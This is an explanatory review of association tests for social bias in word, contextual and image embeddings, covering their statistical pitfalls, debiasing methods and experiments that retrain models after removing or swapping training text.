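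Tests on sentences can cover ideas that single words can't express. One test used the sentence "[name] is an engineer with superior technical skills" to look for the double bind in which people see successful women as less likeable. This version showed no significant bias after correction for the number of tests. Significant associations of women's names with incompetence appeared only in the control versions, which used plain templates that are less like what an employer might write.

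### Words in varying contexts

Another approach still places the word in a sentence but uses the word's own vector rather than the sentence's. In *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, Tan and Celis (2019) ran 92 association tests, including 21 on intersectional groups (defined by two categories at once, such as Black women). They still used templates, so each score came from a few artificial contexts.

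In *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, Guo and Caliskan (2020) replaced the templates with real sentences. For their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), they searched 500 million Reddit comments from 2014 for sentences containing the words on the WEAT lists. They drew one context at random for each word, calculated d from the resulting vectors, and repeated this 10,000 times. Sampling is necessary because even twenty words with two contexts each allow 1,048,576 combinations.

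The outcome is a distribution of effect sizes instead of one number. To summarise it, Guo and Caliskan borrowed a random-effects model from meta-analysis, treating each draw like a separate study whose true effect may differ from the others:

combined effect size = Σ(vᵢ × dᵢ) / Σvᵢ, where vᵢ = 1 / (variance within draw i + variance between draws)

The combined effect sizes for four models, all released in 2018 or 2019, were:

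| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 1.40 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Instruments and weapons, pleasantness | 1.56 | 0.94 | 1.12 | −0.27 |
| European and African American names, pleasantness | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

For ELMo, the flower test now gives a large effect, where the single-word version of SEAT had found none. Real contexts evidently helped.

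Guo and Caliskan rank ELMo as the most biased model and GPT-2 as the least, and suggest that the more a model adapts a word's vector to its context, the weaker its general stereotypes become. The first two rows of the table cast doubt on this ranking, because by the same measure GPT-2 associates flowers with pleasant words barely more than it does insects, and associates weapons with them more than it does musical instruments. Vectors that change a great deal with context may scatter the words within each list, which would lower d for any association, harmless or not. A developer who used CEAT to choose the least biased of the four models would pick GPT-2, but its score may be low only because the test works worst on it.

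Nearly all the p-values are below 10⁻³⁰, even for effects that barely differ from zero, so they don't help distinguish large effects from negligible ones. The researcher chooses the number of draws, and the standard error of the combined effect size shrinks as that number grows. When Guo and Caliskan used 1,000 draws instead of 10,000, the effect sizes changed by less than 0.1, but five results were no longer significant.

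CEAT's distribution of scores is useful because it shows that the same words in the same model can produce a strong stereotype in some contexts and the opposite in others. A score from a few templates is therefore only one of many possible results. However, the method requires access to the model's vectors. Guo and Caliskan could not test GPT-3 because OpenAI's interface did not provide them, and outside auditors cannot use CEAT on any model whose owner keeps its vectors private.

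### From words to pictures

Image models also produce embeddings, one vector per picture. *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020) introduced the Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT), which applies the same formula as WEAT to sets of pictures instead of word lists. Researchers have since run similar tests on models that combine images with text.

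Researchers tested two image models from 2020, iGPT and SimCLRv2. Both had learned from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million web images, without using labels that identified, for example, a man, an office or a wedding. Any association therefore had to come from what appears together in the images.

Pictures of abstract ideas are hard to find. An image search for "pleasantness" returns mostly cartoons and pictures of the written word. The researchers instead searched for concrete things that people had rated as pleasant or unpleasant in an earlier experiment, such as a rainbow or a morgue. Where a human IAT had used pictures, they reused them if they could. For the other tests, they chose pictures with plain backgrounds wherever possible, so that lighting and scenery would not affect the results.

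At least one of the two image models, iGPT and SimCLRv2, showed the human association in eight of 15 tests. In the gender and career test, the effect size (d) was 0.62 for iGPT and 0.74 for SimCLRv2. Both models also placed White faces closer to tools and Black faces closer to weapons, with effect sizes of 0.86 and 1.38 respectively. Two of the eight tests are versions of this weapon test, one with the original pictures and one with more modern objects, so the count slightly overstates how varied the evidence is.

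Chance is unlikely to explain the results as a whole. Steed and Caliskan ran 15 tests on each of two models and counted p-values below 0.1 as significant. This is a lenient threshold, and 30 tests would produce about three false positives if the models had no associations. They found 13 significant results. To check the error rate, they also shuffled the flower and insect pictures into 1,000 random groupings, and 10.3 per cent of these were significant at the 0.1 level, close to the expected 10 per cent.

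Misses were a bigger problem than false alarms. The standard race test, with six pictures per group, showed no significant association in either model, and the scores (−0.62 and −0.57) were in the opposite direction from people's. When the same test was run on iGPT with a different set of 40 pictures per group, the score was 1.16, in the same direction as people's (p < 0.001). A developer who ran only the first test would have passed a model that the second test flags. The disability test had only four pictures per group, which allows 70 ways to split the pictures, so its p-value could not have fallen below 0.014 however strong the association was.

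### What a positive score establishes

A high d with a low p-value shows that the association is present in the representation, at least between the particular words or pictures tested. Steed and Caliskan add that the result extends to the concepts behind them, such as "Black people" or "career", only if the samples represent those concepts well. The evidence that they do is good for GloVe, because several word lists and a second embedding method gave similar results, but it is much weaker for contextualised models.

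The score doesn't show where the association came from. Steed and Caliskan suggest that White people may lie closer to pleasant pictures because they appear in more of ImageNet's wedding photographs, and the test counts weddings as pleasant. Black people would then score lower even with no hostile images in the data, and the remedy would be to add pictures rather than delete any. But hostile images could produce the same score, and the researchers did not retrain the models to find out which explanation is right. Finding the source takes a separate method, such as the one in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*.

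The score also does not establish an effect on a decision, which depends on the rest of the system too. A small case study by Steed and Caliskan shows harm that a low score can miss. They cropped ten computer-generated portraits, five of women and five of men, below the neck and had iGPT complete each one eight times. It added a bikini or a low-cut top to 52.5 per cent of the women's pictures, and a suit or other work clothes to 42.5 per cent of the men's. Ten faces are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference between the women's and men's pictures is large. The significant scores for iGPT came from a middle layer of the network. The test had found very little significant bias in the features that the model uses to predict the next pixel, and so to draw these pictures.

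## Mathematical and robustness checks on the embedding scores

An embedding can score high for an association that is absent from its training text, and low for one that is strong there. The causes include the choice of test words, how common those words are, the shape of the embedding space and poor translation. Debiasing can also lower a score without removing the association it was meant to detect.

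### Choosing the words

The effect size d becomes meaningless when the word lists are very short. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proves that with one target word on each side, d is always 2 or −2, its highest and lowest possible values, however small the difference between the two words.

Researchers can easily get the result they want by choosing the attribute words. "Door" came out as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman", with an effect size (d) of 2 each time. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe both results as highly significant, with p-values of 0, but two target words can be split in only two ways, so neither p-value can be below 0.5 if ties are counted.

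The tests by Caliskan and colleagues had between 6 and 32 words per target list, so swapping one pair of words would rarely reverse a result. But longer lists have their own problems. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 lists from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research. One list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", which would place women close to domestic work in almost any text. The unpleasant words in the WEAT include "jail", "poverty" and "cancer". If a newspaper reports accurately that a group has a high imprisonment rate, the group's names may move closer to "jail", and the test will count this as unpleasantness.

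Word lists can also be too similar for a test to detect an association. Two lists of surnames, one meant to represent Black Americans and the other White Americans, both contained "Harris" and "Robinson". Antoniak and Mimno ranked every word in the vocabulary along the direction that should separate a pair of lists, then scored how far apart the two lists were in that ranking, from 0 to 1. Career and family words scored 0.93, and the two surname lists scored 0.05. A test with these surnames would probably miss even a strong racial association.

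To see how much the choice of word list matters, they took six published lists of female words and measured how close each was to unpleasant words in two sets of book reviews. In reviews of romance novels, the six lists gave similar results. In reviews of history and biography, the results varied widely, so a researcher comparing how the two genres portray women could find a large difference or none, depending on the list. A permutation test does not detect this problem, because it only reshuffles the words already on the lists.

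### An alternative to the WEAT

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed replacing the WEAT with the relational inner product association (RIPA). It starts from pairs of words that differ mainly in the attribute of interest, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". Subtracting one vector from the other in each pair gives a set of difference vectors, and the main direction they share (their first principal component) becomes b, a vector of length 1. The score of a word w is then:

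β(w; b) = w · b

The RIPA score is the cosine similarity of w and b without the division by the length of w. If b is (0.6, −0.8) and w is (2, 0.5), the score is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, which puts w on the male side if the pairs were subtracted as "man" minus "woman". RIPA also omits the WEAT's final division by a standard deviation, so a tiny association gets a tiny score.

If a word2vec embedding reproduces the word counts perfectly and a single pair (x, y) defines b, the RIPA score of a word w is proportional to log[p(w|x) / p(w|y)], where p(w|x) is the probability of finding w near x. For the pair ("man", "woman"), a score of zero means that w is as likely to appear near "man" as near "woman".

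This makes it possible to compare the association in the text with the one in the embedding. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained word2vec on Wikipedia and found that the average strength of the gender association in 68 stereotyped words rose from 0.25 in the text to 0.45 in the embedding. The score for "nurse" went from −0.19 to −1.05, where negative means female. In 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average hardly changed (from 0.125 to 0.119). They attribute the increase to shared contexts, which can bring two words close together in the embedding even if the words seldom appear side by side. A developer who uses an embedding to score training data is therefore partly measuring the effect of the embedding method.

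RIPA works best for gender because gendered words form natural pairs, whereas "pleasant" and "unpleasant" words, or Black and White names, have no obvious partners. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) notes that RIPA scores words one at a time, while indirect stereotypes are undesirable only in aggregate. RIPA also has no significance test.

### Rare and common words

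A word's vector depends on how common the word is as well as on its meaning, so a score can show an association that the text doesn't contain. This happens partly because a vector's length varies with the word's frequency, and cosine similarity divides by length. Suppose a word w appears near both "he" and "she" exactly as often as word frequencies alone would predict, so that its inner product with each is the same, say 2. If w has length 2, "he" has length 5 and "she" has length 4, the cosine similarities are 0.20 and 0.25, and w looks slightly female. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that in word2vec, under ideal conditions, an unbiased word gets a WEAT association of zero only if the two attribute words are equally common.

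Frequency also affects where a word's vector lies. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, shuffled all the words in the English Wikipedia, which preserved each word's frequency but destroyed its context. All similarities should then have been about equal, but common words ended up close to other common words, and the two directions in which the vectors varied most were closely related to frequency. The researchers suggest that the vectors of rare words spread out because their contexts are noisier, while the vectors of common words reflect almost nothing but their frequency.

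In Wikipedia, "he" appears 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, measured gender bias in shuffled text and found that words with more than about 10,000 occurrences leaned male, with large effect sizes. In GloVe, rare words leaned female. Randomly ordered text contains no stereotypes, so these results are false positives.

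Changing the frequency of one word can reverse the result. Valentini and colleagues deleted random sentences containing "he" until about 10,000 occurrences of the word were left, while "she" stayed almost as common. In the resulting GloVe embeddings, "war" and "battle" were closer to "she" than "hostess" was.

van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, tested whether this matters for race. They trained word2vec on tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas, ran the race WEAT for each area, and compared the scores with local averages on the human IAT. The correlation was 0.23. With a control for the share of Black residents, the association fell to 0.12. When they controlled instead for how often Black names appeared relative to White ones, it fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant.

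Their explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones. Rare names therefore end up near rare words, which are more often negative, and an area with few Black residents gets a high anti-Black score. Consistent with this, areas where surveys found more racial resentment had lower WEAT scores (a correlation of −0.19), whereas a valid measure should give them higher scores. The control could also have removed a real effect, if people in areas with few Black residents do write more negatively about them. But the shuffled text shows that frequency alone can produce a score.

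A corpus may score badly because it rarely mentions a minority, and filtering out documents about that minority could make the score worse. A few documents can also shift the embedding of a rare name more easily than that of a common one.

A simple way to measure bias without embeddings is to count how often words occur together. Valentini and colleagues tested log[P(x|A) / P(x|B)], which compares how likely the word x is to appear near female words (A) and male words (B). In the shuffled text, it showed a slight male bias at all word frequencies, but the bias didn't change much with frequency. The measure detects only words that appear near each other, and misses associations that arise through synonyms and shared contexts.

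### What debiasing leaves behind

Bolukbasi and colleagues, whose 2016 method removes a gender direction from words that should be neutral, defined that direction as the main one shared by ten differences such as "he" minus "she". If g is the gender direction with length 1, the debiased vector is:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

A further step adjusts pairs such as "he" and "she" so that every neutral word is equally close to both. A test that uses those pairs will then show no gender bias in a neutral word such as "nurse".

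Removing the gender component from a word embedding still leaves "nurse" close to other words that were associated with women. In an invented embedding with three numbers per word, the first number represents gender. "Nurse" is at (−0.5, 0.8, 0.1), "receptionist" at (−0.4, 0.7, 0.2) and "engineer" at (0.5, 0.1, 0.8). Debiasing sets the first number of each word to zero. The cosine similarity of "nurse" and "receptionist" is still 0.99 afterward, while that of "nurse" and "engineer" is only 0.25. Anyone who knows that "receptionist" was associated with women can therefore guess that "nurse" was too.

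Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, checked how much gender information remained in two debiased embeddings. These were word2vec after the projection method and GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in the last number of each vector, which users can then drop. They first ran an algorithm to sort the 500 most male-associated and 500 most female-associated words into two clusters without gender labels. They then trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gender-associated words to predict the original gender association of 4,000 others.

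| Test (guessing gives 50%) | word2vec, before and after debiasing | GloVe and GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% and 92.5% | 100% and 85.6% |
| Correct predictions by the classifier | 98.25% and 88.88% | 98.65% and 96.53% |

The choice of words probably helped, because gender is easier to recover from the most strongly associated words than from typical ones. But these are the words that debiasing most needs to change, and removing the measured direction left nearly all of their gender information in place.

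The WEAT could still detect some of the bias that remained after debiasing. When Gonen and Goldberg used first names in place of words like "he" and "she", which the debiasing had handled directly, all three standard gender tests remained significant in both embeddings. A developer should therefore not evaluate debiasing with the same words used to perform it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that a slightly modified projection method is equivalent, under certain conditions, to training on an unbiased corpus. The guarantee covers only the word pairs that define the gender direction, so it doesn't contradict the clustering results. Removing the difference between "man" and "woman" doesn't necessarily remove the difference between "policeman" and "policewoman".

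They also found that the original method often changed the wrong words. A classifier chose the properly gendered words to leave unchanged, and its list included "wolf_cub" but not "godfather". Among strongly gendered analogies, debiasing with this list preserved 80 per cent of the stereotyped ones but only 16.5 per cent of the appropriate ones, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". A better rule for choosing words lowered the first figure to 36.7 per cent and raised the second to 94.9 per cent.

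Recoverable gender information does not by itself cause discrimination, since a later system might not use it. But a screening tool trained on biased hiring decisions could learn to use it even if the embedding passes a WEAT.

### When all vectors point the same way

In many contextual models, almost all vectors point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) measured it in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* by taking 2,000 random vectors from each of seven models and averaging the cosine similarity of all pairs. The average was 0.06 in word2vec, 0.19 in GloVe, 0.82 in BERT, 0.95 in RoBERTa (a model closely related to BERT) and 0.997 in GPT-2.

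A large component that all vectors share can hide their differences. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Adding 10 to every entry gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), whose cosine similarity is 0.995.

The few directions with the most variation dominate the cosine similarity. These directions may have little to do with meaning, so words can look alike or different for irrelevant reasons. Uniform compression would not change d, but this distortion is uneven, so it can raise a score, lower it or reverse its sign.

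Ono and colleagues correct for this with ZCA whitening. They estimate the average vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the entries vary together, from up to 100,000 samples, and then transform each vector x:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Subtracting μ removes the component the vectors share. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) shrinks high-variance directions and stretches low-variance ones, while moving the vectors as little as possible overall. Afterwards, the average similarity between random pairs was close to zero in every model. In GPT-2, the correlation between cosine similarity and human ratings of word relatedness rose from 0.26 to 0.62, so the correction evidently recovered some information about meaning.

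The researchers then ran the ten original WEATs on all seven models. Of the 70 results, 12 lost significance after whitening and 10 gained it. In GPT-2, the score for associating musical instruments with pleasant words and weapons with unpleasant ones went from −0.87 to 1.05. The model had the usual association, but the test showed the opposite before whitening. This confirms May and colleagues' warning that a null result does not show that a model is free of bias.

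Eight of the 12 results that lost significance after whitening were race tests. In a small version of GloVe, for example, one race effect dropped from 0.95 to 0.24. These results may have been false alarms, but whitening can also erase real associations. In one RoBERTa-based model, it reduced the effect for instruments and weapons from 1.47 to 0.15. A developer should check that such harmless associations survive whitening before trusting a low score for race.

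Another approach avoids cosine similarity. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, trained a classifier to separate 25 pleasant from 25 unpleasant words and used the direction it learned as a scale of pleasantness. On a separate set of words, the scale's scores correlated with people's ratings at between 0.75 and 0.87 in four language models, which is a better check than most association tests get. However, models split many words into pieces, and the correlations fell to between 0.37 and 0.71 when the researchers used the first piece of each word instead of the last. The training words also came from the WEAT, so "jail" and "poverty" still count as unpleasant.

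Fine-tuning reshapes a model's embedding space, so the original and fine-tuned versions can score differently for purely geometric reasons. To address this, *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes each sentence by its cosine similarities to 1,000 fixed anchor sentences. Both versions of the model process the same anchors, so their lists of 1,000 numbers are comparable. The researchers measure whether sentences about a group lie closer to positive or to negative sentences, and subtract the original model's result from the fine-tuned model's.

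They tested this on Llama, Mistral and Gemma models that they had fine-tuned on harmful and harmless data and then blended in different proportions. The shift in the score correlated with the change in biased output in 15 of 18 settings, and the strongest correlation was 0.84. In one setting for Gemma, the smallest model, the correlation was −0.04. The method could help flag a fine-tuned version that has become more biased, but it can't show that a model is unbiased, because the shift is zero if the original was already biased and fine-tuning changes nothing.

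### Word lists in other languages

Translating a word list literally can change what it measures. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, found two main faults in an existing Spanish version of the WEAT. It kept English names such as "Amy", which are uncommon in Spanish-speaking communities and sound upper class there. For "firearms" it used *arma de fuego*, a three-word phrase with no vector of its own, although most Spanish speakers would just say *armas*.

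Grammatical gender can also distort the scores. Spanish nouns are masculine or feminine, and nouns of the same gender lie closer together in an embedding. The science words *ciencia* (science) and *geometría* (geometry) are feminine, as are the arts words *escultura* (sculpture) and *novela* (novel), so grammar moves all four closer to words for women. The WEAT subtracts one list's average from the other's, which cancels this effect only if it is equally strong in both lists. If one list has more feminine nouns, its subject will look more female regardless of what Spanish speakers think about women and science.

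Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced many of the nouns with adjectives that have masculine and feminine forms, such as *científico* and *científica* (scientific), and used both. They also wrote a new test for bias against migrants, because the original race tests reflect American prejudices. They took its names from a study of which first names Spanish speakers consider upper or lower class, reasoning that class and migrant status are closely related. The test might therefore measure prejudice about class instead. Names are also rare on Twitter, where the researchers applied the test, so word frequency is a problem here too.

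Prompted tests on chat models have the same difficulties when they use translated lists. Liang and Mahmoud (2025), in *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, used DeepL to translate IAT word lists into Chinese, Arabic, French and Spanish, then compared GPT-4's answers across languages. A difference between two languages could come from the model or from names that are familiar in one language and foreign in the other.

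### Which errors better tests can prevent

Most of these problems can cause errors in both directions, but some lean one way:

| Problem | Likely error | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Very short or hand-picked lists | Either, depending on the words | Several longer lists, chosen before seeing the results |
| Attribute words that already refer to the group | False alarm | Reading the lists and removing such words |
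| Two lists that overlap | Miss | Checking that the embedding separates them |
| Unequal word frequencies | Often a false alarm about the rarer group | Words of similar frequency, or a comparison with shuffled text |
| Debiasing aimed at the tested words | Miss | Different test words, clustering and classification |
| Anisotropy | Either | Whitening, with flowers and insects as a check |
| Fine-tuning that reshapes the space | Either | Shared anchor sentences |
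| Literal translation and grammatical gender | Either | Local names and words in both genders |

Problems with word lists are the easiest to fix, since they mostly require care. Problems with word frequency are harder. Comparing a score with one from shuffled text requires training a second embedding, which only someone with the corpus can do. Minority names are also often rare in any text, so a tester may not find enough common ones to match for frequency.

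Hidden associations are the hardest to rule out. A classifier can show that gender is still recoverable from the embeddings, but if it fails, a different classifier or different training words might still succeed.

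## Retraining experiments that remove documents from the training data

The most direct way to use an association test as a data filter is to find the documents that raise the score, delete them and retrain the model. Marc-Etienne Brunet and three colleagues at the University of Toronto did this for GloVe embeddings in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*. They checked their predicted score changes by retraining, so their results measure the actual effect of deleting text.

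### How much one document contributes

Brunet and colleagues define the differential bias of a document as the score with the document minus the score without it:

ΔB = B(embedding from the whole corpus) − B(embedding from the corpus without the document)

B can be any bias measure, and in these experiments it was the WEAT effect size d. If ΔB is positive, the document raises the score, so deleting it should lower the score.

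The most direct way to find a document's ΔB is to delete the document, retrain and compare the results. The larger of the two corpora contains 1.4 million newspaper articles, so testing each one separately would take about 160 years if each retraining took an hour.

Random variation is a second obstacle. GloVe training starts from random numbers, so two embeddings trained on the same text get different scores. For the newspaper corpus, the score linking science with men and arts with women averaged 1.14, with a standard deviation of 0.124 between runs. The article that raised this score most added 0.38 per cent, or about 0.004, by the method's estimate. That standard deviation is almost 30 times as large, so a single retraining would not reveal the article's effect.

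### Estimating the change without retraining

GloVe starts from a table, X, of how often each pair of words appears close together. X is the sum of the tables for the individual documents, so deleting a document means subtracting its table.

Training then adjusts the numbers in wᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ to bring this sum close to log Xᵢⱼ for every pair of words i and j that appear together. Here wᵢ is the embedding of word i, uⱼ is a second vector for word j as a neighbour, and bᵢ and cⱼ are single-number adjustments. When training has finished, no small change to wᵢ reduces the total error, so the slope of the error with respect to wᵢ is zero. Subtracting a document changes the counts Xᵢⱼ, so the slope is no longer zero.

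An influence function, a tool from statistics, estimates how far wᵢ would have to move to reach the new minimum. It divides the change in slope by the curvature of the error:

w̃ᵢ ≈ wᵢ − Hᵢ⁻¹ [gᵢ(X without the document) − gᵢ(X)]

In this formula, gᵢ is the slope for word i and Hᵢ is the Hessian, the table of curvatures. For example, suppose a model consists of one number fitted to 1,000 values by least squares, so it equals their average, which is 5. Deleting a value of 9 leaves a slope of 8, and the curvature is 2,000, so the estimate moves down by 8/2,000 to 4.996. Refitting the model gives the same answer to three decimal places. The approximation is less accurate when a large share of the data is deleted.

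The full Hessian for the newspaper embedding would be about 86 million by 86 million. Brunet and colleagues avoided this by treating the neighbour vectors and the adjustments as fixed. Each word's embedding then depends only on its own row of counts, and its Hessian is 200 by 200. They also needed new vectors only for the WEAT words that appear in each document, and the science test has 32 WEAT words in total. They used these vectors to recalculate d for each document, then ranked the documents by ΔB.

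### What retraining showed

The researchers used the Simple English Wikipedia, with 29,344 articles and 17 million words, and 20 years of *New York Times* articles, with 976 million words. They ran two WEATs on each corpus. The first tested the association of science and arts with male and female words, and the second tested the association of musical instruments and weapons with pleasant and unpleasant words. They chose the second because few people would object to that association.

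For each test and corpus, they deleted the articles that the method ranked as raising the score most, in sets of 10 to 1,000 for Wikipedia and 100 to 10,000 for the *Times*. They also deleted sets of the articles ranked as lowering the score most, and random sets for comparison. They then trained five new embeddings with each set removed, to average out noise.

The predicted scores matched the retrained ones closely, with an r² (share of variation explained) of at least 0.985 in all four combinations. Of the 40 targeted sets, 38 changed the score significantly when removed, compared with two of the 36 random sets, which is about what chance would produce at the 5 per cent level. The method underestimated the change when a deletion reversed the sign of the score, but it still ranked the sets correctly.

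Deleting 1,000 *Times* articles, or 0.07 per cent of the corpus, was enough to reverse the science score, so that science became the more female subject. Brunet and colleagues also compared their method with a simpler one, which recalculates the WEAT directly from co-occurrence counts after subtracting each document. For the science test on Wikipedia, the retrained GloVe scores changed as follows:

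| Articles deleted | Chosen from counts | Chosen with influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4% | −40% |
| 30 | −23% | −57% |
| 100 | −50% | −147% |
| 300 | −67% | −187% |

A fall of more than 100 per cent means the association reversed. A developer who wants a score near zero therefore has to choose how many articles to delete, and can easily delete too many.

The deletions also reduced measured bias in word2vec, another type of embedding. When the researchers deleted the 10,000 *Times* articles selected using GloVe's scores and trained word2vec on the rest, its bias score fell from 1.35 to 0.11. This is encouraging for developers who want to choose documents with a model that needs little compute before training one that needs much more, but word2vec and GloVe are closely related methods and these embeddings were the same size.

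Accuracy on word analogies did not noticeably change. The researchers did not test whether any system built on the embeddings treated men and women more equally. They used the same word lists to choose the articles and to measure the effect of removing them. A second measure, which projects words onto a gender direction, also moved as expected, but they built it from the same lists. Gonen and Goldberg's work on debiasing shows that an association can disappear for the tested words and remain for others.

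### Obituaries of astronomers

The article that raised the science score most was an obituary, "Kaj Aage Strand, 93, Astronomer At the U.S. Naval Observatory". The top 25 also included several other obituaries of male astronomers and a report naming 60 new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", about unequal pay and recognition, was at the other end of the ranking. Most of the 50 most influential articles were similarly easy to explain.

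These obituaries can raise the score without containing a prejudiced sentence. They accurately describe particular scientists as men, and a filter that deletes them also removes their information about astronomy, a loss that analogy tests would not detect.

Articles can also lower the score for reasons that have little to do with women's place in science. Reports on the risks of hormone therapy were among the articles that lowered it most, presumably because they mention women alongside scientific research. Another was "Einstein Letters Tell of Anguished Love Affair", and "Einstein" is one of the test's eight science words. A guide to events on Long Island raised the score even though it advertised an astronomy evening run by a women's science group.

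Some of the most influential articles contained related words but none of the science or arts words on the lists. These articles affected the score through shared contexts, so a search for articles that mention both "science" and "he" would miss them.

Many of the articles concern astronomy because "astronomy" is the rarest word on the science list. Suppose it appears 300 times near male words and 100 times near female words, while "technology" appears 30,000 and 10,000 times. Both ratios are 3 to 1. Deleting articles that contain 200 of each word's male co-occurrences reduces the ratio for "astronomy" to 1 to 1, but the ratio for "technology" only to 2.98 to 1. The WEAT gives every word on a list the same weight, so "astronomy" affects the average as much as "technology" does.

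Brunet and colleagues confirmed this pattern across the WEAT words. The logarithm of a word's frequency accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in how far the word moved after the deletions. They warn that somebody could use this to manipulate the test. A company that had to pass a WEAT could remove a few articles about astronomy and leave nearly all the text about men, women and technology in its corpus unchanged.

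### Balancing and swapping instead of deleting

Developers can also change an association by balancing the corpus so that the groups appear equally often in the same contexts. Equal total mentions are not enough, because a corpus could mention women as often as men and still describe most engineers as men.

*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) proposed counterfactual data augmentation, which balances gender in each context separately. A program uses a dictionary of pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress", to find sentences with gendered words, and adds a copy of each sentence with those words swapped. In the example from *It's All in the Name* (2019), the corpus keeps "the woman cleaned the kitchen" and gains "the man cleaned the kitchen".

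Suppose 1,000 sentences about engineers contain 900 uses of "he" and 100 of "she". Balancing them by deletion would mean discarding 800 sentences. Augmentation keeps every sentence and adds a copy with the pronoun swapped, which gives 1,000 uses of each but doubles the number of sentences to 2,000. A variant called counterfactual data substitution swaps words in the original sentences instead of adding copies. Swapping a random half would give about 500 of each without adding any sentences.

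Swapping gendered words can cause errors that deletion cannot. A simple program turns "Queen Elizabeth" into a king, so later versions leave gendered words unchanged when they refer to a named person. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) shows a dictionary changing a woman's Bachelor of Science degree into a man's "Spinster of Science". *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example of a man who has hot flushes because of the menopause. Swapping is harder in languages with more grammatical endings because, as *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) notes, a program must find and change every word that agrees with the person.

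### Language models retrained on changed text

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, compared deletion with swapping in small language models. They trained each model from scratch on variations of a corpus of about 100 million words, roughly as many as a child encounters by age 13. One training run took about 30 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), while training BERT takes more than 500.

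The researchers measured bias with two sets of sentences, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Each item contrasts a stereotype with an alternative, such as the same sentence about another group, and the score is the percentage of items for which the model assigns the stereotype a higher probability. A score of 50 means no preference. The researchers averaged the two scores and measured language ability with separate tests of grammar and general knowledge.

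| Change to the training text | Bias score | Language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Adding gender-swapped copies of sentences | Clearly lower | Slower to improve, then almost the same |
| Adding as many random duplicates | Slightly lower | A similar loss |
| Deleting all toxic sentences | Clearly lower | Slightly worse |
| Deleting as many non-toxic sentences | Fell less than with toxic deletion | Slightly worse |
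| Rewriting toxic sentences politely with a chat model | Slightly lower | Slightly better |
| Randomly changing the gender or race of people in the text | Lower than with swapped copies | Slightly better |

The random duplicates and deletions control for the effect of damaging the model. Language models that perform better also tend to show more stereotypes, with a correlation of 0.83 across nine small models, so any change that damages a model might lower its bias score. The random changes did similar damage but reduced bias less, so the content of the sentences must matter.

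The toxic sentences made up 3.4 per cent of the corpus, and the researchers found them with classifiers for toxicity and hate speech, without an association test. Such a filter would not remove the obituaries of astronomers. Rewriting the toxic sentences had surprisingly little effect. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the chat model may have introduced its own biases. Another possible reason is that the model was instructed to keep the meaning, and a polite sentence can express the same stereotype.

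They propose small models as a cheap way to test changes before training a large one. Across six debiasing methods applied during or after training, their cheapest model responded much like BERT, with a canonical correlation of 0.98. This statistic is calculated from the best-matching combination of the measured changes, so it can overstate the similarity when there are so few methods. BERT is also tiny by current standards. The small models were too weak for realistic tasks, so the experiment does not show whether any of the changes reduced discrimination.

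Two studies changed the training text of larger models. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of open language models for research, reported that swapping gendered pronouns did not greatly reduce accuracy at predicting missing words. *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped pronouns only in documents that mention stereotyped professions, then tested how well models worked out whom a pronoun refers to. The gap in accuracy between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences narrowed in models of two sizes, and narrowed more in the billion-parameter model, which was more biased to begin with. This is better evidence of a practical benefit than a lower WEAT score, because the gap measures actual errors.

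Deleting a whole source of text has less predictable effects. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training data. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50 on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. Every model with a source left out scored higher for stereotypes about physical appearance on CrowS-Pairs.

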